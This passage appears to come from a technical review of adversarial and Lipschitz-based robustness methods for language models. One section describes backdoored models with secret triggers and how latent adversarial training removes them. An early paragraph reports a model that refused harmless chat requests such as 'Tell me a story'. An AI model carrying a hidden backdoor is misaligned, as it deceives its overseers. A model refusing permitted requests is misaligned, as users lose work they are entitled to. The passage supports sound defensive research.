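Stronger perturbations increased robustness but lowered ordinary performance, as with images. The strongest perturbations made a Gemma model highly robust but useless. The chosen settings caused small losses on standard benchmarks.

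Those benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless requests, however, because many of them do not use the chat format in which people normally talk to the model. The R2D2 model scored well on such benchmarks but refused harmless requests in chat format, such as "Tell me a story". Its refusals depended partly on the grammatical form of a request rather than its content. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests. Clean accuracy in image classification does not measure such refusals separately, so robust language models need a separate test for them.

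#### How far the protection reaches

An older comparison was less favourable to embedding-space training. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing the input text gave better robustness, while perturbing the embeddings mainly improved generalisation. One would expect this if the embedding search stays too close to the original tokens. The newer results come from a different task, in which the model must keep refusing a known kind of request.

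A later method, MixAT, adds some text attacks to embedding-space training and improves on it with a comparable running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why embedding perturbations can protect against text attacks. Its model uses a simplified, linear form of attention and a linear embedding, so the argument may not apply fully to real language models.

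### Adversarial training on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the search from the embeddings to the activations in later layers. The idea is that these layers represent a text's meaning more abstractly, so a small shift there may have the same effect as a large change to the text.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit for each. As in the embedding-space method, they searched for perturbations that would elicit a specific harmful answer. They combined the method with embedding-space training and compared it with refusal training, which uses the same kind of examples without perturbations. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-instruct. The average covers six kinds of test, including asking the harmful question directly.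 MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training | Average attack success | Most successful attack | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100.0% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone removed more than two thirds of the average attack success with no measurable drawback. Adding the perturbations removed most of the rest, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much computation. The last row includes both kinds of perturbation, so the effect of the latent search cannot be isolated from it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding the latent search to embedding-space training gave the best average robustness on Llama-2. They could still get around the Llama-3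 model's defences by hand, and they tested no model with 10 billion parameters or more.

#### Finding a failure without its trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been deliberately trained to show only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. It resembles the narrow spike in the first section because ordinary examples and random noise are very unlikely to hit it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors without knowing the triggers, by searching for shifts in the activations that produced harmful answers in general.

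A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one backdoor, the average score with the trigger present was −6.95 originally, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with latent perturbations. Without the trigger, the perturbations lowered the score only slightly, from 4.13 to 3.92. They greatly improved the removal of all five backdoors and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point relative to preference training alone.

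The same study suggests that a model can behave better and still keep a dangerous capability. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples. The retraining recovered on average 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained with the standard methods and 59.9% in those trained with latent perturbations.

### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

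Most work on Lipschitz-based guarantees for transformers concerns images, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). Newhouse, Hess and colleagues kept a Lipschitz bound on language models throughout training, but had to change several parts of the standard transformer design to do so (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025).

An ordinary transformer block adds its output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks allow a total of 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead,

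$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, so a block with a constant of 1 leaves the total at 1. They also scale down the dot products in attention, remove layer normalisation, and limit how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Attention still has a finite bound only because these limits keep the activations bounded.

On a small Shakespeare dataset, a model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger unconstrained model, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that this baseline may not have been well tuned. Loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the best loss to 1.20.

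The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. (The accuracies are not comparable with those on Shakespeare, because the task is different.)

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |
| None (standard design) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |

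A loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, and 3.28 to about 27. To match the standard design, the constrained model needed a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. Each weight matrix could then stretch its input by up to 16 times, and these factors multiply across layers. Attention increases the total further because its bound also grows with the activations.

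A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ makes the certified distance far smaller than the smallest number single-precision arithmetic can represent, even if the margin is large. A guarantee can use only this bound, although the true Lipschitz constant may be much lower. On a sample of text, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one, which suggests that this model operates far from the worst case assumed in the calculation.

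Even the bound of 10 offers little protection against a changed word. The embeddings have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so two at right angles can be 1.4 apart. Replacing one with the other could change the scores by a root-mean-square amount of up to 14 without violating the bound. Newhouse and colleagues ran their attack test on CIFAR-10, using two networks with the same clean accuracy of 45%. A small network with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy under attack more slowly than one with a bound of 7,619. This supports the link between Lipschitz bounds and robustness for images but does not test it for text.

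Other follow-ups have different aims. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses a Lipschitz-constrained optimiser to help language models learn artificial languages. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) adds a margin penalty and finds that performance falls less under random embedding noise, which again tests average behaviour.

### Noise and adversarial training on the same model

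Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared noise with adversarial training directly in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned each model with random perturbations of its activations, adversarial perturbations of the same activations, or adversarial perturbations of its input (for text, its embeddings). The adversarial perturbations were untargeted, chosen only to raise the loss. They then tested the models on attacks and backdoors that were not used in this fine-tuning.

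On ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy throughout. The differences were much smaller for a text classifier that recognised descriptions of injuries. For this classifier, latent adversarial training was best where clean and robust performance mattered about equally, but not everywhere. It improved the overall trade-off by only about 1% compared with embedding-space training.

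For text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat, latent adversarial training removed backdoors better than embedding-space training on one dataset but worse on the other. In some configurations, all three methods made a backdoor stronger, even though the training data did not contain its trigger.

The comparison with noise is limited because the random perturbations had the same length as the latent adversarial ones. A text of 100 tokens in this Llama model has 409,600 activation values per layer. In the linear approximation, a random vector with that many values has about 1/640 of the effect of a worst-case vector of the same length. The noise may therefore have been so weak that training with it was close to ordinary fine-tuning. Much stronger noise might have worked better, or it might only have damaged the model.

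No published study appears to compare a Lipschitz method with noise injection or adversarial training on the same language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that penalties on the Jacobian or on sensitivity to random noise usually take less computation than adversarial training but can protect less against targeted attacks. This general judgement agrees with most of the image results, but it does not come from a controlled comparison.
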